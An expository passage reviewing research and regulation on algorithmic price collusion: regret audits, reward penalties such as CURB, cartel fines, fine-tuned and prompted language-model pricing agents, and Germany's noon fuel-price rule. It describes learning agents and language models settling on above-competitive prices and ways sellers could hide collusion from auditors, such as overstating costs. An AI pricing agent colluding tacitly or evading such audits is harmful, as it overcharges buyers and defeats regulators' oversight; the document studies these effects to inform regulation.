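The 2025 refinement doesn't require a seller to try every price. For a price the program never charges, the auditor assumes the highest sales compatible with the data. Since raising a price can't increase sales, an untried price of 3.00 could have sold at most as much as 2.99 did. A shop that prefers prices ending in 99 therefore loses almost nothing by never trying round numbers. A seller that charges only 5 and 10 fares worse, because the auditor will assume it could have sold as much at 9 as at 5. If the algorithm changes its behavior slowly, the auditor also doesn't need the exact probabilities and can estimate them from the prices charged over time.

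### What a seller can hide

An auditor who doesn't know a seller's costs can mistake a collusive price for the competitive price of a seller with higher costs. In the four-round example, suppose the seller and its rival had both charged 10 in every round. If the seller's unit cost were 8, it would have earned 1 per round whether it matched its rival or undercut at 9, so its regret would have been zero. The actual seller also sold at 4, so no assumed cost brings its swap regret below 1.25. Sellers that keep their prices steadily high are therefore harder to catch than sellers whose prices vary.

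Hartline and colleagues show that ordinary learning agents can benefit from this without anyone lying to them. They ran two memoryless Q-learning agents with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 for a million rounds, 100 times over. The agents mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, where the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the auditor knew its cost fairly precisely and pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was possible. (This comparison leaves out the margin for error. With it, neither agent could have passed after a million rounds.)

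In the standard market, two sellers charging the monopoly price would pass the audit if the auditor accepted a unit cost of 1.53 instead of 1. Hartline and colleagues would treat a failed audit as illegal in itself, but they concede that an authority may first have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. An authority could require software vendors to log the costs their customers enter. A seller can also ignore information that would have led it to charge less, and its records won't show this.

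The audit would also fail some sellers that price badly without colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a profit-seeking firm has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. Asker and colleagues' results strengthen the argument by showing that two firms can both earn more by choosing the worse learner. The audit would catch these firms without anyone having to prove why they chose it.

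### High prices when only one seller complies

The argument that prices will be competitive does not hold if only one of two sellers has low swap regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same product, which costs nothing to supply. Each round, one buyer willing to pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper seller. The competitive price is close to zero. The first seller runs a no-swap-regret algorithm.

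Suppose the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every round. If the first seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Its algorithm learns to charge 0.5, which maximizes this average at 0.25. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer therefore pays 0.375 on average, even though the second seller's prices don't respond to anything and the first seller is only maximizing its own earnings.

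Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. Suppose the second seller earns *c* per round. It can't earn more than it charges, so it must charge at least *c*/2 in at least a fraction *c*/2 of the rounds. The first seller could have charged *c*/2 throughout and earned at least *c*²/8 per round, allowing for ties. Because its algorithm has no regret, it must earn at least about that much. The buyer pays the sum of the two profits, and neither is near zero.

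The profits guaranteed by the proof are tiny, but the second seller can do far better than random pricing. It wants the first seller to charge a high price, so it should make low prices no more attractive than high ones. It can do this by choosing its own prices so that the chance of exceeding any price *p* from 0.368 to 1 is 0.368/*p*:

| First seller's price | Chance that it makes the sale | Its average profit |
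|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.368 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.368 |

The first seller is now indifferent between all these prices, and a slight adjustment at the top makes it prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts it about 63 percent of the time, at an average price of 0.58. It also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically, for lists of up to 200 prices.

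Neither seller could gain much by switching to another algorithm. The first seller's algorithm finds its best price, and no algorithm can do better against a rival that always draws from the same distribution. A theorem by Deng and co-authors shows that the second seller cannot earn more by changing its distribution over time. This is because, in the rounds when a no-swap-regret algorithm charges a particular price, that price is close to its best reply to what the rival did in those rounds.

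Here prices stay high even though no seller threatens another or fails to maximize profit, the two causes economists have usually given. A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would therefore not apply to these sellers.

But the second seller would fail the regret audit, as Hartline and colleagues point out. With the first seller's price just below 1, the second could have made every sale at 0.98 instead of earning 0.37, so its regret is about 0.6 per round. In practice it could not have earned this much for long, because the first seller's algorithm would soon have undercut it. The audit catches this arrangement because regret is calculated without that reaction. The counterexample therefore defeats a voluntary standard or a law that covers only the largest firm, but not a rule that binds both sellers.

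Such a standard would also be hard to sustain voluntarily. If both sellers comply, they earn almost nothing in this market, but if only one complies, both can earn 0.37. The second seller therefore has an incentive not to comply, and the first has no reason to object.

### How many sellers have to comply

One compliant seller achieves more in a market with many competitors. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers the same kind of market, where the cheapest seller takes every sale, and begins with *N* sellers whose agents sustain a high price. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, which the paper uses to model a person setting prices by hand.

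If that seller had been earning no more than the median, the average price falls to at most a fixed multiple of (ln *N* + 1)/*N*. When *N* sellers share the profit from a monopoly price of 1, a seller in the lower half earns at most about 2/*N*. Because the agents were in equilibrium, switching can't earn it much more. If the others often left their prices high, a no-regret seller could undercut them and earn more than this, so its low profit means that they don't. In the worst case that Collina and colleagues construct, the price after the switch is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.10 with fifty.

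The result can fail if the seller that switches was the most profitable. Suppose one seller charges just under 1 and takes the whole market, while the rest stay at 1 because they fear each other's retaliation. If the leading seller adopts a no-regret algorithm, it keeps charging the same price. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators pay attention to the less profitable sellers, whereas an authority would naturally start with the market leader.

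The other agents might also notice that a seller has switched and adapt to it. They can then keep the price close to 1 however many of them there are, by letting the compliant seller have the sales. Two or more compliant sellers are much harder to accommodate, because they undercut each other. With *M* of them, the average price can't stay above *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), whatever the other sellers do:

| Compliant sellers | Highest average price they allow |
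|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

This limit requires only low ordinary regret, so in a large market a regulator might get most of the benefit by making five sellers comply. With two sellers, it would need both to have low swap regret. Markets with two or three sellers are also where the German petrol study found its largest increase in margins. All these figures come from markets where the cheapest seller makes every sale. Some brand loyalty among buyers would weaken the pressure that compliant sellers put on the others.

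### A conflict with bans on implicit communication

Some laws and bills on pricing software are meant to stop algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a complete ban of this kind is incompatible with learning to compete. They count information as valuable if it lets a player earn more than any single fixed action would have, meaning the player has negative ordinary regret. They prove that in some games a no-swap-regret algorithm facing another learner can't avoid generating such information, even if each observes only its own payoffs.

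Their simplest example has three actions, whose payoffs depend on which of two states the world is in:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second state | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first state lasts for 50 rounds and the second for another 50, and the player doesn't know when the change will come. It has to play action 1 for practically all of the first 50 rounds, because otherwise it would have regret if the first state continued. This earns it 25. After the change, it can play action 1 for at most 25 more rounds. If it continued longer, its total from action 1 would be negative, and it would have done better to play action 3 in all the rounds where it played action 1. It must play action 2 in the remaining rounds, at least 25 of them, because action 3 would earn less there. Its total is at least 25 − 25 + 25 = 25, while the best single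 action would have earned zero. The player does better because it learned from its own payoffs when to switch.

In the full proof, a second learning algorithm replaces the changing state. Like most standard algorithms, it shifts gradually from one action to another. The first algorithm detects the shift, so the two in effect exchange information without sharing any data.

This is a good argument against requiring algorithms to be fully independent of each other. It is weaker against the measures Hartline and colleagues list as examples, including the Justice Department's case against RealPage and the New York and California laws. The games in the proof are built to produce the effect. In the standard test market, no-swap-regret sellers settle on one competitive price and have nothing useful left to signal. A no-regret algorithm also doesn't need competitors' private lease data, because it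 can learn from its own profits. Hartline and colleagues themselves support closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information, so a regulator could keep the RealPage limits and also audit regret.

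## Adding penalties to the reward

An audit of regret catches a seller only after it has charged high prices. A designer could act earlier by changing the reward the agent learns from, subtracting a penalty from profit when the agent reacts to a rival's price cut or when its price exceeds an estimate of the competitive price.

### A penalty for reacting to price cuts

Sivachandran and Paleja penalize reactions with a method called CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection). Under Harrington's ban, an authority would search finished software for rules that punish rivals, whereas CURB penalizes such rules while the agent is still learning.

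The software keeps a record of the last 500 periods. It counts a rival's price as a cut if it was below the median of the rival's recent prices. It then compares how often the agent charged each price right after a cut with how often it did so at other times. The difference is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\big|\Pr(p \mid \text{rival cut}) - \Pr(p \mid \text{rival did not cut})\big|$$

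A distance of 0 means that the agent charges the same mix of prices in both situations, and 1 means that the two mixes have no price in common. Here is a small example with three prices:

| Agent's price | After a rival's cut | At other times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| 1.65 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 1.80 | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

The gaps add up to 100 percentage points, and half of that is 0.5. The agent's reward is its profit minus a multiple λ of the distance:

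$$\text{reward} = \pi - \lambda\,\text{TV}$$

Sivachandran and Paleja express profit as a share of the monopoly profit. With λ at 0.2, the agent in the example therefore loses 10 percent of the monopoly profit each period, while an agent that always charges the competitive price loses nothing.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem behind CURB concerns penal codes, the punishment schemes that Abreu described in the 1980s. If a penal code sustains a high price, the punishment must cost the seller that cut its price some amount Δ in later profit. To cause that loss, the punisher has to change its own behavior, so the distance can't be smaller than

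$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta}{\pi_{\max}-\pi_{\min}},$$

where the denominator is the gap between the highest and lowest profits a seller can earn in one period. Let α be the error rate in classifying price cuts. The theorem states that if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{\max}-\pi_{\min}}{\varepsilon^*-2\alpha},$$

then any penal code on which the agents settle involves no punishment.

Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because agents that have never tried undercutting can stop punishing and still charge a high price. The theorem also applies only to outcomes that are penal codes between two sellers, and it doesn't guarantee that learning settles. In the audit of 1,024 trained pairs, at most one could have qualified as a penal code, because in every other pair at least one agent could have earned more with a different strategy.

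The proof seems to have a gap. Once an agent has settled on a strategy, it receives the same penalty whatever price it charges in a given period, so the penalty doesn't change which price has the highest estimated value. According to the proof, the agent would still do better with a strategy that never punishes, because it would then receive no penalty. But Q-learning compares individual prices rather than whole strategies, and its updates wouldn't reveal that advantage. The case for CURB therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

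Sivachandran and Paleja's experiments also used much smaller penalties than the theorem requires, with λ from 0.05 to 0.5. In the standard market, profit per period ranges from about 0.091 to 0.427, a gap almost equal to the monopoly profit of 0.337. Since ε* can't exceed 1, λ would have to be at least about 1 even if the software classified every price cut correctly. To rule out a trigger strategy at a price of 1.775, λ would have to exceed 3.4. For a punishment that lasts only one period, the bound is close to 70.

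### Synthetic price cuts

CURB also adds invented experience, which Sivachandran and Paleja call belief injection, to deal with high prices that don't depend on punishment. Every 100 periods, each agent receives five made-up records in which it cuts its price while its rival keeps charging the high price. The agent's earnings in these records are calculated from the demand formula. For example, an agent charging 1.775 would learn that it could earn more that period by charging 1.60.

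This is a limited form of counterfactual updating, and it has the same drawback, since a real firm would have to estimate the demand formula.

### The simulated results

The main experiment used the standard market with two Q-learning sellers and ran each setting 20 times for three million periods. Without intervention, the sellers charged about 1.82 and the profit index was 0.88. The index stayed close to 0.88 with λ at 0.05, fell partway at 0.1, and dropped to 0.003 at 0.2, where the sellers charged about 1.473, the competitive price. The price list must have included the competitive price, unlike the original list.

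A rough calculation suggests why the effect begins around there. Without intervention, each seller's profit exceeded the competitive level by about 30 percent of the monopoly profit. If an agent's prices after a cut are completely different from its other prices, a λ of 0.05 removes about a sixth of that gain, 0.2 removes two-thirds, and 0.5 removes more than all of it.

With λ at 0.2, the penalty alone lowered the index only partway, and the synthetic price cuts alone had hardly any effect.

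With three sellers, a λ of 0.2 was only partly effective, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. That value also removed collusion in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, and it worked better there than giving the agents only noisy information about their rivals. CURB also substantially lowered the index for agents that use a small neural network instead of a Q-table.

Sivachandran and Paleja also compared CURB with platform rules that steer buyers toward cheaper sellers. Agents trained under those rules scored 0.07 and 0.04 when the rules no longer applied. Testing without the rules gives CURB an advantage, since a platform would normally keep them in force.

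### Why it works without real threats

CURB's success is slightly puzzling. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited trained pairs, they found that most Q-learning agents can't deter a rival that plans ahead, so CURB would seem to have few real threats to remove.

However, the penalty doesn't depend on whether a reaction would deter anyone. Q-learning agents react to almost any change in a rival's price, and those reactions increase the distance even if a clever opponent could exploit them. The synthetic price cuts then give the agents the experience of undercutting that they lack.

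The synthetic price cuts didn't work without the penalty, so a lack of experience was probably not the whole problem. They likely failed because real price cuts still provoked a reaction. In the audit, that reaction usually made a one-period cut unprofitable, and CURB's agents have 20 real experiences for every synthetic one. When the penalty suppresses the reaction, the real experiences begin to match the synthetic ones. This suggests that the reactions help keep prices high.

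A less favorable explanation is that the penalty reduces the reward for an agent's real experiences but not for its synthetic price cuts, which are rewarded with profit alone. Price cuts therefore look better by comparison, and they might do so even if the penalty had nothing to do with the rival's behavior. Subtracting a penalty of similar size at random could test this, but Sivachandran and Paleja didn't run that experiment.

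One test forced a seller to cut its price after training. A rival trained without intervention followed the price down, and both prices recovered within a few periods. A rival trained with only the penalty, at a λ of 0.5, did not respond. The paper doesn't report this test for the full method, and its experiments only paired agents that had trained together.

More capable learners could be harder to keep from colluding. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, some of the actor-critic agents may have learned real threats of retaliation, and nobody has tried CURB on them. Synthetic experience may also transfer poorly to language models. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training of small language models, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations similar to those where the wars had been forced.

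### What the penalty costs an honest seller

Costs and demand never changed in these experiments, so the results don't show what is probably CURB's main drawback. Suppose the wholesale price of petrol alternates between 1.00 and 1.10, staying at each level for a few weeks. Two competing stations would charge about 1.473 when the wholesale price is low and 1.563 when it is high. If the rival charged the lower price one day, a station almost always charges the lower price the next day, because its own costs are low too. The distance is then close to 1 even though neither station is punishing the other.

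With λ at 0.2, the penalty would be about 0.067 per period, or 30 percent of the competitive profit. The agent could avoid it only by ignoring its own costs.

The total variation distance also ignores how far prices move. An agent that always responds to a cut by lowering its price by one cent has a distance of 1, the same as an agent that starts a price war. Sellers that only maximize current profit lower their prices somewhat when a rival does, so the penalty would discourage normal competition as well.

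Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can choose what counts as a price cut, so one remedy might be to compare only periods with similar costs and demand. Each comparison would then need more data, and the designer would have to know which changes matter.

### A penalty for exceeding the competitive price

CURB's penalty has no effect on a seller that charges a high price unconditionally. A penalty on the price itself would, whether the price came from threats, coupling or too little exploration. Let *p̂* be an estimate of the competitive price. A simple version is

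$$\text{reward} = (p-c)\,q - k\,\max(0,\,p-\hat p)\,q.$$

The last term multiplies the number of units sold by the overcharge, which is the amount by which the price exceeds the estimate *p̂*. When *k* is 1, the penalty cancels all the extra revenue from charging more than *p̂*, so the agent never gains by doing so.

A smaller *k* makes high prices less attractive but doesn't remove the incentive to charge them. In the standard market with a correct estimate and *k* at 0.5, the price that maximizes the sellers' joint reward falls from 1.925 to 1.817. That price also becomes harder to sustain, because a seller that undercuts it can avoid the penalty. Sustaining 1.817 under a trigger strategy requires a discount factor of about 0.28 without the penalty and 0.69 with it, so agents with the usual factor of 0.95 could still do it.

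*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) also uses a reward that falls as prices rise, but gives it to a platform that decides which sellers to display. Few studies directly test such a reward on the sellers themselves. Penalties have a longer history in the theory of cartels, where courts impose them.

### Fixed fines and damages

Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, studied a cartel that risks detection whenever it changes its price. Raising the price quickly makes buyers suspicious, so the cartel raises it gradually. If the authorities catch it, each firm pays a fixed fine plus the damages accumulated from overcharging.

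A fixed fine does not affect the price the cartel eventually reaches. By then the price has stopped changing, so lowering it slightly would reduce neither the risk of detection nor the fine. Unless the fine is large enough to stop the cartel from forming, the cartel therefore ends up at the monopoly price, just as it would without antitrust law.

Suppose the reward in the standard market subtracts a fixed fine of 0.05 whenever the price exceeds *p̂*. At the monopoly price, each seller still keeps 0.287, more than the 0.223 it earns at the competitive price. Because the fine is the same at every price above *p̂*, sellers gain nothing by choosing a lower price that is still above *p̂*. A fine above about 0.115 would make even the monopoly price worse than competing.

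Damages work differently because a lower price reduces them. In Harrington's model, the long-run price maximizes profit minus a multiple of the overcharge on current sales, which is the formula above with

$$k = \frac{\delta\,\varphi\,\gamma}{1-\delta\beta(1-\varphi)}.$$

Here φ is the chance of detection per period when the price is steady, γ is the multiple of damages the firm expects to pay, and β is the share of past damages that remains provable after each period. Harrington cites an estimate that a price-fixing cartel has about a 15 percent chance of being indicted in a given year. Using that figure for φ, suppose a tenth of past damages becomes unprovable each year and the annual discount factor is 0.95. Then *k* is about 0.52 if firms pay single damages and above 1 if they pay treble damages.

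The result about fines depends on detection responding to price changes. If high prices themselves raised suspicion, a fixed fine would also lower the long-run price somewhat. Harrington doubts that the price level is the main trigger for detection, because cartels would then raise prices sharply at first and slowly lower them. The cartels he cites initially raised prices over many periods.

Penalties can also backfire. *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) shows how antitrust laws can make a cartel more stable and so let it charge more. The penalty on overcharges in the reward formula should avoid this, because it makes undercutting more attractive.

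### A test with language models

Garra based a penalty on Harrington's model and applied it to pairs of language models in the standard market. The software adds each seller's overcharge to a running total that decays by 10 percent a round, then subtracts a share of that total from the seller's profit. The share grows if the average market price has been high for 25 rounds or has just risen. The models receive only the remaining profit and are not told about the penalty.

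These are the results for the prompt that stressed profitability, with seven runs for each treatment:

| Treatment | Average price | Index by prices | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that a regulator is watching | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Penalty on overcharges | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 |

With the prompt that encouraged exploration and undercutting, average prices were slightly below the competitive level in all three treatments. Garra searched the models' written plans and found no clear sign that the models had detected the penalty.

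The penalty seems to have lowered prices more than its formula can explain. If both sellers charged 1.775 for a long time, the penalty would take about 23 percent of their profit, but they would still keep more than they could earn by competing. Under the formula, their joint profit would be highest at a price of about 1.65, where each would keep about 0.269 after the penalty. The models' prices ended up well below 1.65. Perhaps the models reacted to falling profits by trying lower prices without working out which price was best, or perhaps seven runs are too few to be reliable.

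The experiment also used the exact competitive price to calculate the penalty. A real authority would have to estimate it.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

In the standard market, the competitive price equals unit cost plus a markup:

$$p = c + \frac{\mu}{1-s},$$

where *s* is the share of potential buyers each seller serves at that price. An authority that knows demand but misjudges cost will therefore get *p̂* wrong. The table shows what happens when the true cost is 1:

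| Estimated cost | *p̂* | Price if the sellers compete | Price with the highest joint reward, *k* = 0.5 | Price with the highest joint reward, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.286 | 1.286 | 1.855 | 1.286 |
| 1.00 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.817 | 1.473 |
| 1.20 | 1.650 | 1.473 | 1.784 | 1.650 |
| 1.53 | 1.925 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.925 |

With *k* at 1, the estimate works like a price cap. If it is too high, the sellers can collude up to the cap without penalty. An estimated cost of 1.20 would allow them a profit index of 0.58. If the estimate is too low, it hurts sellers that were competing all along. At 1.286, they would earn 38 percent less than at the true competitive price.

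Costs also change. If unit cost rose to 1.30 while the estimate stayed at 1.473, competing sellers that should charge about 1.736 could not pass on the increase without losing reward. They would earn 56 percent less than they should.

With *k* at 0.5, colluding sellers charge more when the estimate is too low than when it is correct. Harrington found the same effect in his cartel model. A lower estimate raises the damages on every unit, and the sellers can reduce the damages by selling fewer units at a higher price. If the authority sets *p̂* as low as cost, the penalty takes half of the profit at every price, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. An authority therefore can't make a moderate penalty stricter by deliberately setting the estimate too low, and doing so would mostly hurt the sellers that were already competing.

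The regret audit that Hartline and colleagues propose also depends on cost estimates, but it resolves uncertainty about them in sellers' favor. A penalty in the reward instead requires a single cost estimate, and one that is too high or too low does harm.

### Fine-tuning a model's objective

A designer can also try to change a language model's objective by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, instead of adjusting its profit in each round. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using examples from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. One version learned to maximize its own payoff. The other, which they call moral, gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player made the same choice.

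They then put pairs of identical models in the standard market with the same two prompts that Garra used. The table shows average prices in the last 20 of 300 rounds, from three runs each:

| Model | Prompt stressing profitability | Prompt encouraging undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested version | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral version | 1.639 | 1.436 |

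Both versions charged less than the original model, and the moral version charged least. The moral objective favors higher prices between sellers, however, so this result is not good evidence that moral training reduces collusion. Under that objective, each seller considers what it would earn if the other charged the same price, and those earnings are highest at the monopoly price. According to the demand formula, two sellers that followed the objective exactly would charge about 1.71 whichever prompt they received.

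The moral version charged less than that under both prompts. Lu and colleagues consider its low prices consistent with moral preferences, which is plausible only if the model had also come to care about buyers, who don't appear in the objective. Since fine-tuning on one game changed prices in a way that doesn't follow from the objective, a firm or regulator would have to test such a model in the market where it will operate. Changing the prompt still moved the moral version's price by 0.20, more than the difference between the moral version and the original model under either prompt.

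### Why a firm would accept a penalty

In CURB's main experiment, moving from collusive to competitive prices reduced each seller's profit by about 31 percent. If only one firm adopted the penalty, it might not lose profit at first. By charging 1.473 while its rival stayed at 1.775, it would earn slightly more than when both charged 1.775. But the rival's profit would fall by about half, and the rival would soon cut its price too.

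Lu and colleagues suggest that firms might want models that are less likely to collude because tacit collusion carries regulatory risk. That risk is small while such collusion remains generally lawful, as Chica and colleagues note. A ban like Harrington's would increase it, and a firm could then use CURB to reduce its chance of breaking the law. An authority could also require a penalty in a settlement with a software vendor, much as the RealPage decree restricts data.

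The authority would then have to specify details such as λ, because a firm could include CURB's penalty with λ at 0.05 and keep nearly all its collusive profit. A penalty tied to the competitive price would give each firm a reason to overstate its costs. Both penalties exist only inside the software, so the firm pays nobody and can remove them by changing a line of code.

Real damages are harder to escape, but a learning agent is unlikely to respond to them on its own. For an agent that reprices hourly with a discount factor of 0.95, money lost six weeks from now has almost no weight, and a court case takes years. The people who run the firm can look that far ahead, and if they expected to pay damages, they would have a reason to include the expected cost in the agent's reward.

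## Limiting when and how often prices change

A penalty on high prices doesn't limit how often an agent can change its prices. A regulator could limit price changes directly, either by making them less frequent or by fixing when they happen. Rules on petrol prices often do both, although making sellers change prices less often and making them change prices at the same time can push prices in opposite directions.

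### When one seller reprices faster

Online retailers differ widely in how often they change their prices. Brown and MacKay, who proposed banning algorithms from using competitors' prices, showed that this difference alone can raise prices, even if no retailer makes threats or uses an algorithm that learns badly.

Suppose one seller in the standard market sets its price once a day, while the other can reprice at any time and always charges the price that is most profitable at that moment. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast one lowers its own almost at once, so the cut wins few customers. If the slow seller raises its price, the fast one raises its own a little too. The slow seller therefore does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast one undercuts it at about 1.54.

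The table applies the demand formula to a slow seller that reprices once a day and a rival that reprices at different speeds. The rival's first price change of the day always happens at the same time as the slow seller's.

| Fast seller reprices | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
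| Twice a day | 1.541 | 1.502 | 0.232 | 0.252 |
| Every hour | 1.629 | 1.540 | 0.237 | 0.290 |
| Continuously | 1.638 | 1.545 | 0.237 | 0.295 |

The fast seller only maximizes its current profit, so a ban on punishing rivals for cutting prices would not cover it. Capping the discount factor wouldn't help, because the fast seller responds before the slow seller's day is over. The slow seller has no reason to buy faster software, since it would earn less if both repriced at the same moments. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cite earlier work in which firms choose how often to reprice and slower technology can be profitable.

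The price here returns to 1.473 if both sellers reprice equally often and at the same moment. A rule that only slows repricing may achieve much less. For example, a limit of one change a day would not affect a seller that reprices weekly, and a rival that reprices daily could still respond to that seller's price on six days out of seven.

Slower repricing should also make retaliation less of a deterrent, because a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra customers for longer, but this hardly matters on any realistic time scale. The trigger strategy sustains the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least 0.39 per period. If a firm discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a period would have to last about 19 years for the factor to fall that low.

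### Simultaneous and staggered repricing

Most simulations make both sellers reprice at the same moment. Conjeaud and colleagues instead gave each Q-learning seller a clock that rings at random times but at a steady average rate. When one seller's clock rings, that seller reprices, and the other does so at the same moment with probability *q*. Each seller keeps its price until its next repricing, then learns from the average profit it earned in between.

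The value of *q* can represent the effect of a demand surge that hits two shops at the same time and might lead both to reprice, a platform's choice of when to process each seller's changes, or how quickly a program notices and responds to a rival's new price.

The results depend on what the agents can see:

| What the agent can use | Staggered repricing (*q* = 0) | Simultaneous repricing (*q* = 1) |
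|---|---|---|
| Nothing about past prices | Close to competitive | High prices through coupling |
| Rival's average price since the agent's own last change | Profits barely above those from random pricing | Collusion |
| Rival's current price | Collusion | Collusion |

Coupling between memoryless agents works only if they return to the high price together. When repricing is staggered, an agent that returns to the high price does so while its rival is still charging the low one, so it earns little and soon lowers its price again. To check this explanation, Conjeaud and colleagues had two agents, each choosing between two prices, reprice simultaneously 100,000 times, then switched them to staggered repricing. Before the switch, the agents alternated between high-price and low-price phases. Afterwards, their profit estimates fell and they charged the low price most of the time.

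Agents that see only an average earn a profit index barely above the roughly 0.4 that random pricing earns, which is still far from competitive. Staggering price changes seems to have stopped these agents from coordinating without leading them to compete.

Averages also protect buyers only if sellers change prices at different times. If they all reprice at once, each price stays constant until the next change, so the average is the current price. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms publish averages over time rather than current prices, and that regulators could add random delays to price changes. The two measures would work better together.

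The researchers looked for punishment by forcing price cuts on trained agents and comparing their reactions with those of agents that had barely begun to learn. When agents could see the current price, the trained agents' reactions formed a distinct pattern at every level of *q*. This comparison deals with one objection from the audit of 1,024 trained pairs, which found that prices often recover even when the agents' tables contain random numbers. The comparison doesn't establish that the reactions would deter a rival that plans ahead.

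Conjeaud and colleagues consider simultaneous repricing unlikely in most retail markets, and conclude that worries about memoryless agents may be exaggerated. But they also say it is standard practice for pricing programs to scan competitors' websites and reprice when a competitor does. An instant response makes repricing nearly simultaneous, while a program that responds after a few minutes still reads the competitor's current price, which was enough for collusion in the simulation.

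### Slow repricing and slow learning

Slow repricing is different from slow learning, since a program can change its price every minute and still learn slowly. In the model by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, firms choose slow learning for their short-sighted programs. In their numerical example, a firm whose rival learns at a rate of 1 earns the most by learning at a rate of about 0.91.

Limiting price changes would not stop firms from making this choice, and it could prolong the high prices. A program that adjusts its strategy by a fixed step after each price change would take 24 times as long to come down to the competitive price if it repriced daily instead of hourly.

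Longer delays between price changes help buyers when agents have to learn collusion from scratch, because the learning takes longer. The fastest agents in Calvano and colleagues' study needed 400,000 periods to settle, which would take more than a thousand years at one price change a day, unless firms trained their agents in advance.

### Germany's noon rule

Since April 1, 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. After the Iran war drove up fuel prices, the government introduced the rule to make prices more transparent and reduce sudden spikes.

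Before the rule, prices rose sharply and then fell in a series of small cuts, seven or eight times a day. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that stations at that time changed their prices more than 20 times a day. The rule left one daily peak, which begins at noon. In a June review, the government counted six or seven price changes a day, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung sieht Erfolg der 12-Uhr-Regel für Tankstellenpreise*.

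Such a rule might raise prices because a station that sets its noon price too high can lower it within minutes, while one that sets it too low has to wait a day to raise it. Every station therefore has a reason to start high. Schleswig-Holstein's transport minister, Claus Ruhe Madsen, believes that stations use the noon increase to build a buffer for the rest of the day, according to dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026).

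The rule also removes a risk that used to restrain price increases. A station that raised its price first could lose customers until its neighbors followed, but now they can all raise prices at the same moment. Stations can still punish a rival as quickly as before, because they do so by cutting prices. If a station cuts its price at three in the afternoon and its neighbors match the cut, none of them can reverse it until noon the next day, so starting a price war now costs more.

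The rule could also have helped drivers by showing them when to buy. If enough drivers waited until late morning, stations would have to compete harder for them. In theory, then, the rule could raise or lower prices, though Jung and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Denter in which such a rule may raise expected average prices.

### What happened to fuel prices

Jung and colleagues compared the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after it at roughly 15,000 stations. They defined a station's margin as its price without taxes and fees, minus the average wholesale price over three days. They tested whether margins jumped on April 1, allowing for each station's usual level, any existing trend, weekdays and holidays.

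Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a liter, or 3 euros before tax on a 50-liter tank. The increase peaked at around 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, then settled slightly below 6. Margins rose most at small and independent stations, and about 0.8 cents less at the large chains.

The diesel estimates were between 2 and 3 cents and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that diesel margins stayed the same, because the 95 percent range for the estimate with all the controls runs from about −3 to +7 cents, which includes an increase as large as the one for petrol. Diesel margins were already swinging widely before the rule because the war had caused a worldwide diesel shortage.

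Another study, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, listed by the German research institute RWI, used a statistical model and found that the rule raised retail petrol prices by nearly 5 cents, with no discernible effect on diesel. The other petrol estimate, a 6-cent rise in the margin before tax, adds about 7 cents at the pump once the 19 percent sales tax applies, so the two estimates differ by roughly 2 cents.

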